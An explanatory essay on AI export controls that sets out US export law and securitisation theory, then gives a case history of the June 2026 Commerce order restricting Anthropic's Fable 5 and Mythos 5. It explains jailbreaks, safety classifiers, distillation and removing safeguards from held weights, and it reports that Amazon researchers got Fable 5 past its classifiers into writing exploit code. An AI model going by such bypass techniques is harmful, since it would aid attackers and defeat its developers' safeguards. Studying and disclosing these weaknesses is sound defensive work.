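# Are AI Export Restrictions Justified by Security Risks, or Driven by Competition and Politics?

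## What are AI export restrictions, and how do they work?

AI export restrictions are government rules that limit which foreign countries, companies and people can obtain the technology behind advanced artificial intelligence. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to send the most advanced computer chips to China. It later extended this approach to trained AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before letting any foreigner use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which customers reach over the internet. Officials say these measures are for national security, while critics attribute some of them to political pressure and others to industrial rivalry.

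AI export restrictions are export controls, which are rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or technology to foreign places or people without a government licence. A separate statute covers weapons, while AI is classed as dual-use. The U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions* defines dual-use items as those that have civilian applications and also military, terrorist, law-enforcement or mass-destruction ones. For example, the same processor can rank products for an online shop or run calculations for a weapons laboratory, and examining it won't show how it will be used.

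### Lists, licences and end uses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls on civilian and dual-use items. It does so through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). In the EAR section *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, BIS claims authority over any item that warrants control and that no other agency controls exclusively, whether or not it is dual-use. An "item" can be an object, software or "technology", which here means the information needed to develop, produce or use something.

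The Commerce Control List is at the centre of the system. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* lists its ten categories, which include nuclear (0), electronics (3), computers (4), and propulsion and space (9). Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), in which the first digit gives the category and the letter gives the kind of item, with A for hardware, D for software and E for technology. The most advanced AI chips are in entry 3A090.a. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), this entry covers chips with a "total processing performance", a score for raw computing speed, of at least 4,800. It also covers chips that score at least 1,600 if they pack that speed into a small area.

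Whether an export needs a licence depends on its destination as well as the item's code. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important for AI is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. BIS reviews licence applications under a policy it has announced in advance, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case judgment. Exporters do not need to apply if the transaction meets the conditions of a licence exception.

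Lists of controlled items and countries don't cover cases where the danger comes from the customer, so BIS also uses end-use and end-user controls, which require a licence because of how an item will be used or who will use it. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS describes a rule that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to a subsidiary in a third country. The concern is diversion, in which a permitted user passes a controlled item to a forbidden one. In 2025, BIS had cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries in places where no control applied.

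### Exports that never leave the country, and rules for one company

Under US law, an export can occur without anything leaving the country. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines "export" to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. A foreign person is anyone who is not a citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups. The release can be informal. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its staff and researchers, gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples. If an engineer from India reads controlled design files while in California on a work visa, the employer has exported technology to India.

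The definition of a deemed export covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but not object code, which computers execute. Showing a foreign colleague a program's source code can therefore be a deemed export, but giving them a finished copy to run is not.

BIS usually publishes rules that bind everyone. It can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which says that the company now needs a licence for a named item or transaction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes such a letter as a confidential notice. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and its competitor AMD received is-informed letters in April 2025. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* reported at the time that the letters covered Nvidia's H20 and equivalent chips. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to fall within the limits then in force. According to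 HSF Kramer's *Chipmakers confirm new US export licensing approach consistent with US-China framework agreement*, Nvidia reported that the requirement left it unable to ship $2.5 billion worth of H20s.

The June 2026 order to Anthropic was also an is-informed letter. Such letters appeal to governments because they take effect at once and need no public drafting. But outsiders may not see BIS's reasons or the standard it applied, which makes it harder to judge whether a security claim is sound.

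### Four things a government can restrict

AI export restrictions are limits that governments can place on chips, the remote use of chips, model weights, or access to a model that someone else is running. What crosses the border differs in each case.

Export restrictions on chips control a physical object. Developers train the most advanced AI models on thousands of these chips over several months, so a country that cannot buy them in large quantities has trouble producing such models. People can smuggle chips, but someone still has to sell, transport and install them.

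A company in Shanghai can use advanced chips without bringing them into China by renting time on them in a Malaysian data centre. It sends its data and code there and gets back the results, including a newly trained model. BIS has long held that selling cloud computing is not an export, and the House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 for a bill that would give the agency power over remote access, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) recounts. Since November 2026, BIS has instead regulated remote use through hardware exports, by requiring a licence to ship advanced chips if the exporter knows that the receiving data centre will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country.

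An AI model is a long series of mathematical operations, and its weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how heavily each operation counts. The model's output is close to meaningless before training, but afterwards anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the trained model. Exporting the weights means sending a copy of a file while the owner keeps the original. BIS stressed that this is a poor fit for a system built around shipments, because thieves can send stolen weights anywhere in the world instantly, and a terrorist group that obtained one set could keep the model's full abilities permanently. Some developers publish their weights, and border controls cannot stop the spread of these open-weight models because anyone can already download and run them.

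Hosted access means using a model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's servers. Only requests and answers cross the border, in the form of text, images, or computer code. The provider keeps a good deal of control because it can close accounts, keep records of requests, and run safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Users who want the blocked material look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour instead of a single answer. Someone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards from their own copy, which takes less effort than getting past those of a provider that monitors use.

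A developer who has hosted access to a model but not its weights can still copy some of its abilities through distillation, which involves asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, of distilling its models.

Before 2026, the US government treated hosted access as the safe way to share advanced AI with the world. BIS wrote in January 2025 that under its new control on weights, people everywhere could still use even the most advanced models through applications and programming interfaces. The letter to Anthropic reversed that policy for two models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.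 Lawyers dispute whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

### What the statute is for

Congress set out the purposes of export controls in section 4811 of the U.S. Code, ECRA's statement of policy. The government may restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military strength, to the detriment of US security. It is also meant to control items for use in weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, threatening military programmes, and deliberate, significant disruption of critical infrastructure. That last purpose is clearly relevant to AI models that can help an attacker break into computer systems. Controls are also meant to preserve the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States, strengthen its defence industry and carry out its foreign policy, including the protection of human rights.

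In the third paragraph, however, Congress declared that national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership in the science, technology, engineering, and manufacturing sectors", and that such leadership requires American companies to be competitive in world markets. Under the statute, a technological and commercial lead is therefore part of national security. An official who restricts a technology partly to keep the country ahead may still be serving the law's purposes, and evidence of a competitive motive does not by itself show that the security reason is false.

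The paragraph requires officials to keep evaluating how controls affect American leadership and competitiveness, and to apply what they learn to avoid doing harm. This requirement restrains the use of controls, so the paragraph should not be read as permission to hold rivals back. The next section of the Code, 4812, supports stricter controls. It directs the President to protect American technological advances by prohibiting unauthorised transfers to foreigners, particularly where their countries may pose a significant threat. The aim of staying ahead can therefore support either a stricter control, which denies a rival the technology, or a looser one, which lets American companies sell it and spend the proceeds on research.

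Other paragraphs limit the use of export controls. The government is to use them only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy, and "only to the extent necessary". Congress recognised that controls the United States imposes alone are generally less effective when the items are widely available from foreign sources, and it wanted such controls used only for specific American interests. It also asked for a system that is "transparent, predictable, and timely" and flexible enough to meet new threats. A confidential letter only partly meets these requirements. Congress allowed the President to use these powers only to further all the listed objectives.

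Congress did not include helping one American company against another, or punishing a company for its politics, in the list. The statute partly covers competition between the United States and China, but not a quarrel between Washington and an American developer.

The mixture of aims is older than ECRA. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System* (2021) describes balancing national security and export competitiveness as a problem that has occupied Congress and the executive branch for decades. BIS promises to advance "national security, foreign policy, and economic objectives" and to promote American "strategic technology leadership" in the mission statement it prints under press releases such as *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (An executive order now prescribes the term "super intelligence" for AI.)

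### The control on model weights, 2025–2026

BIS has put model weights on the Commerce Control List only once. It added them under ECCN 4E091 in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule.

To decide which models were dangerous enough to control, BIS used training computation as a stand-in for ability, though it allowed that better measures might appear. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In line with the statute's cautions about controls that one country imposes alone, BIS reasoned that controlling smaller models would achieve little, because their weights were already on computers around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. The government's technical experts judged that models above the threshold would significantly lower the barriers to activities that threaten national security.

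The entry left out open-weight models. BIS knew of none above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model, one with unpublished weights, that was less capable than the best open-weight model in the world, since an adversary would have no reason to steal a model when it could download a better one. The American control would therefore have loosened automatically each time anyone in any country published the weights of a stronger model.

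BIS would presume that licence applications for most destinations should be denied. Companies from the United States and 18 friendly countries and territories, including Australia and the United Kingdom, could use a licence exception if they met security conditions. Giving their foreign employees access to weights did not count as a deemed export under the entry, whereas the 2026 letter to Anthropic covered the company's foreign staff in the United States. The control also applied to weights that foreign developers produced abroad if they had trained the model on chips made with American technology.

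The rule was never enforced. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13 the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the whole rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. BIS said the rule "stifled American innovation". It had appealed to much the same interest, American leadership, when it wrote the rule under Biden.

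The announcement did not repeal the regulation, however. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make risk-based decisions about compliance, and in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General to determine whether the press release was itself a rule. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* noted that the requirements still appeared in the EAR well into 2026. The regulations therefore contained an entry for the weights of advanced models when Commerce acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that June. But BIS had disowned that entry a year earlier, and Commerce's letter relied on other provisions.

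BIS finally removed 4E091 on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new controls in the same rule concern chips, the companies that design and make them, and the data centres that house them.

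## How can a security reason be told apart from a political or commercial one?

BIS cited American leadership both when it wrote the control on model weights and when it later rejected that control. A goal used to justify opposite decisions cannot show why a government acted or whether it was right to act, and those two questions need different evidence.

The motive for a restriction is the reason officials imposed it. Evidence of motive includes what they wrote and said, when they acted and how they treated similar cases. Whether the restriction is justified depends on how serious the danger is, how much the restriction reduces it and what harm the restriction itself causes. Motive doesn't settle this, because an official could issue a sound order out of spite or a useless one in good faith.

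| | Security produced the decision | Something else produced the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **The restriction is warranted** | Officials learn that a hostile state wants a machine for making nerve agents. Only one company builds it, and they block the sale. | A minister who resents a company discovers a dangerous flaw in its product and bans exports. The minister would have ignored the same flaw in a friend's product, but the ban prevents real harm. |
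| **The restriction is unwarranted** | Officials who fear that terrorists will hide their messages ban the export of an encryption program. Anyone can download an equally good one from another country. | A minister calls foreign shoes a threat to the nation in order to protect a donor's factory. |

In both right-hand cases the stated security reason is a pretext, meaning that it did not produce the decision. The economist Adam Smith described a warranted rule with a doubtful motive. England's Navigation Act shut Dutch ships out of much of English trade when the two countries hated each other. Smith thought that some of its provisions might have come from "national animosity" but were as wise as if careful thought had produced them. Weakening the only navy that could endanger England would both satisfy the hatred and make the country safer. Scholars usually conclude that Smith supported the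 act. *Adam Smith and Navigation Acts* disputes this reading based on his other writings, but the example illustrates the distinction either way.

Some theorists make motive part of the justification. Floyd's *When Is Securitization Morally Required* includes "right intention" among the conditions for an emergency security measure to be morally permissible. By that standard, the resentful minister acted wrongly. But lifting the ban would bring back the danger, so the minister's motive is a poor guide to whether the ban should stay. Motive matters more when the evidence is secret and the public has to take officials at their word. Officials who want to act for some other reason have a reason to claim a danger whether or not one exists, so their claim is weaker evidence.

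### The security argument in six premises

To justify cutting foreigners off from an AI model on security grounds, a government needs six premises.

| Premise | What would support it | What would sink it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model has the dangerous capability. | Independent testers get the model to do the task repeatedly in realistic conditions. | The model succeeds only in a staged demonstration, or an expert has to do the hard parts. |
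| 2. The capability could cause serious harm. | Attackers have done great damage by similar means, and the missing skill was what held others back. | Other obstacles would still stop attackers, or victims could quickly repair the damage. |
| 3. Adversaries could not get the same elsewhere. | Other available models fail the same tests. | An open-weight or foreign model passes them. |
| 4. The restriction would keep it from them. | Adversaries lose access and do not regain it. | They return through false accounts, resellers or stolen weights. |
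| 5. The benefit exceeds the cost. | The harm prevented outweighs the losses to legitimate users, even on cautious estimates. | The restriction hampers defenders more than attackers. |
| 6. No milder measure would do. | Officials compared the alternatives and found that each left too much risk. | Better safeguards or checks on customers would have removed most of the danger. |

Most of these premises can be partly true. The third, for instance, depends on marginal uplift, which is how much more a user can do with the model than with the best alternative still available. Combining the premises gives the benefit of a restriction, which is the fall in the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage the attack would do.

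Suppose an attack that would cause $50 billion in damage has a 3% chance of happening within a year. A restriction that lowers the chance to 2% prevents $500 million of expected damage. If attackers have a substitute that is nearly as good, the restriction might lower the chance only to 2.9%, which prevents $50 million. A restriction that costs $200 million is worth having in the first case but not in the second, although the model is equally capable in both. To justify a restriction, the government therefore has to show that it reduces expected damage by more than it costs, which is possible even when an attack is unlikely.

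It is fair to judge officials on the evidence they had when they acted. Floyd does this when comparing emergency measures with less harmful options. Officials may take an emergency measure before trying anything else, provided they expect it to work best. They have a duty to take it only once plausible alternatives have failed, or when there is clearly no time to try them, as when missiles are already in flight. A government can therefore satisfy the sixth premise without trying every milder measure, but it must have compared them with the one it chose.

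Showing that a security interest exists does not settle which measure should protect it. *The Concept of National Security* points out that the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, leaves governments free to choose among tariffs, bans and subsidies. Each could protect a vital industry, but at very different costs.

### Is an economic lead a security goal?

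The second premise is about harm, and officials may fear a slower harm than a cyberattack, such as a rival country overtaking their own. Under ECRA, a technological lead is part of national security.

The case for this view is serious. Armed forces buy chips and software from companies that mostly serve civilian customers, so a country with a strong commercial industry can usually equip its forces better. Sales also pay for further research. And if friendly developers reach a dangerous capability a year before hostile ones, defenders have a year to repair the systems it threatens.

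Adam Smith generally favoured free trade but made an exception for industries that a country needs for its defence. Britain's defence depended on its sailors and ships, and the Navigation Act reserved much of the country's trade for vessels with British owners and crews at least three-quarters British. Smith accepted that the Act made Britain poorer, because driving away foreign sellers also drives away buyers, but he held that defence "is of much more importance than opulence".

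The objection is that almost every industry helps an army somehow, so the security argument could justify any protectionism. *Security Exception in WTO Law* cites an example from the GATT records, Sweden's 1975 restrictions on footwear imports. The Swedish government argued that the country needed to make its own shoes in case of an emergency.

When negotiators drafted the GATT in 1947, they saw that security and commercial reasons could be hard to tell apart. John Leddy, an American delegate quoted in *The Drafting History of GATT Article XXI* (2018), recalled that the United States had put its trade under rigid control before it entered the Second World War. He said a treaty had to allow such measures, but too broad an exception would let countries adopt commercial measures "under the guise of security". According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, governments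 used the exception sparingly for more than seventy years, but security-based trade restrictions have multiplied recently. The United States maintains that each country may judge its own security claim, but *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* argues that neither the treaty's text nor its negotiating history supports that position.

The objection defeats a general appeal to leadership, but not a specific claim that outsiders can test. Smith named a rival, the navy that made it dangerous, and the sailors and ships that Britain needed in response. Officials who justify a restriction by an economic lead should likewise be able to name the military advantage the lead brings, estimate how long that advantage will last, and show that the restriction prolongs it. It is hard to show that a restriction prolongs the advantage, because a ban also costs domestic companies revenue and gives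 foreign customers a reason to buy rival products.

### Why governments give security reasons

*Security* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) sets out the theory of securitisation, which explains what officials gain by calling something a security matter. The theory treats security as a type of politics that can extend to almost any subject. An official makes a "securitizing move" by presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so grave that nothing else will matter if it is not addressed. If the relevant audience agrees, the official can set aside rules that would normally apply. When an issue is merely politicised, governments debate and fund it, but the usual rules still hold.

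In an earlier essay, *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compared using the word "security" to making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act. Regimes in communist Eastern Europe treated almost any contact between their societies and the West as a possible threat, and claimed the right to use all necessary means against it. Wæver concluded that people in power can always try to gain control of an issue by calling it a security problem, and that it is hard to stop them from doing so for selfish purposes. But the attempt can fail. In 1989 the regimes collapsed when members of the elite lost confidence in them and nobody would call the others to order.

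Wæver went further and denied that any true standard of security exists for testing such claims. Critics who say that an elite's "security" is really class interest assume that authentic security exists independently of elites, and Wæver considered that assumption wrong. If Wæver is right, there is little point in testing the six premises. Floyd disagrees, and ties the duty to take emergency measures to the available evidence, whatever officials believe. Each is partly right about export controls. Officials and their audiences decide whether to treat a model as a security problem, but they can be factually wrong about whether cutting off access makes an attack less likely.

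Applying the theory also means asking which rules officials set aside and whom they had to persuade. Congress granted the power in advance, so BIS can send an is-informed letter without first convincing a wider audience.

Officials also need the means to cut someone off. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how global business supplies them. Networks that carry money, information and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect where many others already have. Companies build these hubs to save money or dominate a market. A state with legal authority over a hub can then collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect"), and can limit others' use of the hub or punish them for using it (the "chokepoint effect").

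A state can use a network hub on its territory to gather information or cut others off only if it has domestic institutions that let it give the hub's owner orders. Farrell and Newman compared two networks to show this. Through the messaging system that banks use for international transfers, the United States and its allies could do both. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no institutions for making them exclude other countries.

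Hosted AI models resemble these hubs because customers in many countries depend on a few American companies that can monitor or exclude them. If export-control law covers hosted access, it gives the United States the power to exclude foreigners, which Farrell and Newman found it lacked on the internet. They also noted that their argument is unlikely to apply to commodities with many suppliers. Likewise, an AI provider is a chokepoint only while its customers lack a good substitute, which is again the third premise.

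Weaponized interdependence describes a state's ability to use a network hub, whether to stop an attack or to extract a concession. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it more narrowly as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. One way to tell the two purposes apart is to see what would end the restriction. If officials offer to lift it in return for something unrelated to the danger, they are using it as leverage.

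### Signs of another motive

Officials seldom admit to a pretext, so observers have to infer one from what officials do. Comparing similar cases is often the most informative method. If two companies sell equally dangerous products and the government restricts only the company it has quarrelled with, the danger does not explain the choice. This comparison is weak unless someone has tested both products in the same way, because the products may differ in ways outsiders cannot see, or the regulator may so far have evidence about only one of them.

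A restriction may also fit the stated danger badly. Suppose officials say they fear hostile hackers, but their order cuts off a hospital in an allied country while a company with links to a hostile army keeps its access. They may have had another goal, or they may have written the order in a hurry or had only blunt legal categories, such as nationality, to work with. Haste and blunt categories more easily excuse a rule that covers too many people than one that misses the people it is supposed to target.

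Governments often withhold their evidence, sometimes for good reason. Publishing a working jailbreak would teach attackers how to use it. Secrecy is more suspicious when officials refuse to show the evidence even to people who could examine it safely, such as judges, legislators with security clearances, or the engineers who would have to fix the fault.

An order issued soon after a quarrel also raises suspicion, but officials may have received a new test result that same week, or the quarrel may have been about the danger the order addresses. It helps to know what officials learned just before they acted and whether they began work on the order before the quarrel.

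Exemptions can show what officials value. Paying a fee does not make a product safer, so an exemption that anyone can buy suggests the government wants the money, unless the fee pays for inspections or other safeguards. Exemptions for domestic companies look like protectionism, but they could also have a security reason, because a government can inspect and prosecute those companies more easily than foreign ones.

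### How to weigh the signs

Each sign has an innocent explanation, so its strength as evidence depends on how much more likely it would be under one account than under the other. Even if the government would not have issued an order without its quarrel with the company, the danger could still have been real, because officials may have needed both a danger and a grudge to act.

An observer starts with the odds that the hypothesis is true. For each new piece of evidence, the observer estimates how probable it would be if the hypothesis were true and how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and the observer multiplies the odds by that ratio.

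In an invented example, an observer starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that officials restricted a company because of a grudge, then learns that they left a similar rival alone. Officials with a grudge would have little reason to restrict the rival, so the observer gives its being left alone a probability of 0.6 if the grudge was the motive. Officials worried about the danger would usually restrict both companies, though they might lack evidence about the rival, so the observer gives it a probability of 0.2 if the grudge was not the motive. The ratio of 0.6 to 0.2 is 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

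Some weeks later the government restricts the rival as well. The observer would expect this from officials who had been gathering evidence, and gives it a probability of 0.6 if the hypothesis is false. Officials acting on a grudge would be less likely to do it, though they might to appear fair, so the observer gives it 0.3 if the hypothesis is true. The ratio of 0.3 to 0.6 halves the odds to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%, which is still slightly higher than at the start.

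The method is easy to misuse. The 0.6 in the first step is the probability of the sign if the hypothesis is true, which alone doesn't determine how probable the hypothesis is. A sign that is about equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false should hardly change the odds, even if it looks sinister. If governments withhold their evidence in 90% of pretextual cases and 80% of honest ones, secrecy multiplies the odds of pretext by only 1.125. Signs with a common origin should count only once, so five newspaper stories that rely on the same anonymous official are one piece of evidence.

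The result also depends on the starting point. An observer who first gives the hypothesis only a 20% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 4) ends at about 27% after the same two events. Two careful people can therefore agree on the weight of every sign and still disagree about the motive if one trusted the government more to begin with.

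## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, from June 12 to June 30, 2026. Most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the dispute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote the company three letters, Anthropic published two statements, and the White House adviser David Sacks gave the administration's side in a post on X. Officials and company insiders told reporters the rest, mostly anonymously. The letters and statements establish the dates and terms, but there are conflicting accounts of the phone calls that preceded the order.

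### One model in two versions

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws for general release. It first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers found the same flaws. About 40 more companies then got access (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). By early June about 200 firms had it (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

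On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work, and Fable 5 to the general public. If Fable 5's safety classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

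Anthropic set these classifiers to block too much rather than too little. They block clearly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits (code that uses flaws to attack a system). They also block ambiguous requests, such as one to search a program for vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders do. Finally, they block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifiers but unlock only requests in this margin. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether the June jailbreak was this minor.

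The US government reviewed Fable 5 before its public release, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also reviewed it. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for developers to show their most advanced models to the government before release. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned that it probably could not make any model immune to jailbreaks.

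### From Amazon's finding to the letter

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. In the week of the launch, its researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a scheduled call with White House officials about another matter. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy brought up the finding and that the officials suggested taking it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent had been leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that other companies' models also had concerning cyber capabilities.

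Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) gives a different account, citing a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to an administration request for feedback. Amazon says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Other companies reportedly warned the administration too, and The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* puts their number at five.

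Officials were already considering export controls. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the White House says it threatened Anthropic with them a couple of weeks earlier, when it learned that a foreign company it linked to China had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

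On the morning of Friday, June 12, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". Officials then asked to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person close to the company said they first asked around noon and had Amodei on the phone within 75 minutes.

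Three calls followed. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and far less dangerous than a jailbreak that would unlock the model generally. Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded and urged Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government gave the company 90 minutes on a 1 p.m. call to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Trump personally authorised the restriction, according to Quartz (2026). Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m.

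### What the letter ordered, and why everyone lost access

Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement took effect immediately and would last until further notice. It covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

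Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The letter cited export-control provisions on emerging technologies and on uses by foreign military intelligence, but Harvard Law Review notes that it did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The public therefore first heard about the jailbreak from Anthropic, which inferred that the jailbreak was the government's concern, and from officials speaking to the press.

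The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans in the United States. The company could have enforced part of the order by blocking connections from abroad, although internet addresses are only a rough guide to location. But the order also applied to foreigners inside the country, and a user's citizenship can't be determined from an internet address. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and answering a request from any foreigner among them would have broken the law.

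Anthropic therefore disabled both models for every customer, and they were offline by 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available. The government had imposed a licence requirement, and Anthropic could not block only the affected users at a few hours' notice. Some press reports describe this less exactly as a worldwide shutdown ordered by the government.

### The talks and the partial release

On Saturday, Lutnick and Cairncross spoke with Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, Tom Brown, and its head of public policy, Sarah Heck. Quartz reported that the company also sent three senior technical staff to Washington: security researcher Nicholas Carlini, head of safeguards Dave Orr, and Logan Graham, whose team assesses how risky the company's models are. They met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. By Tuesday those talks had ended with the controls still in place.

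Meanwhile, pressure on the department grew. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a June 18 letter to Commerce about how the action could affect American AI companies and their competitiveness. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

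The same day, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would restore access and include a joint method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is. Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials over the following days, while Amodei took a hands-off role. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this reduced friction. US officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns.

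On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations named in an annex to the letter, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. American organisations had to be listed because, under the June 12 letter, letting one of their foreign engineers use the model counted as an export.

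Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and with committing to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases. Neither Axios, in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, nor Wingrove and Metz could establish which steps had satisfied the department. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

The June 26 letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. Mythos 5 therefore came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards, because the government had approved each organisation that would receive it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners at the administration's request.

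### The terms on which the order ended

Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on both models in a third letter, dated June 30. In a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he tied the decision to BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. He did not explain how BIS had measured those risks or what they had been on June 12. In another post, quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, he gave the two weeks of work with Anthropic a broader purpose, to "ensure alignment across the US Government and strengthen America's leadership in AI".

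Reuters, which saw the letter, reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

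The reported terms do not require guardrails that nobody could bypass, which press accounts during the talks had suggested officials wanted. Anthropic did train a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company accepts that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong".

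In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic set out its promises in more detail than the reports of Lutnick's letter did:

- **Early access.** Government evaluators will get expanded access, before broad release, to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They will also be able to test the safeguards.
- **Warnings.** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
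- **Resources.** Dedicated staff and a "significant compute allocation" will support government testing and research.
- **Common standards.** The company will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

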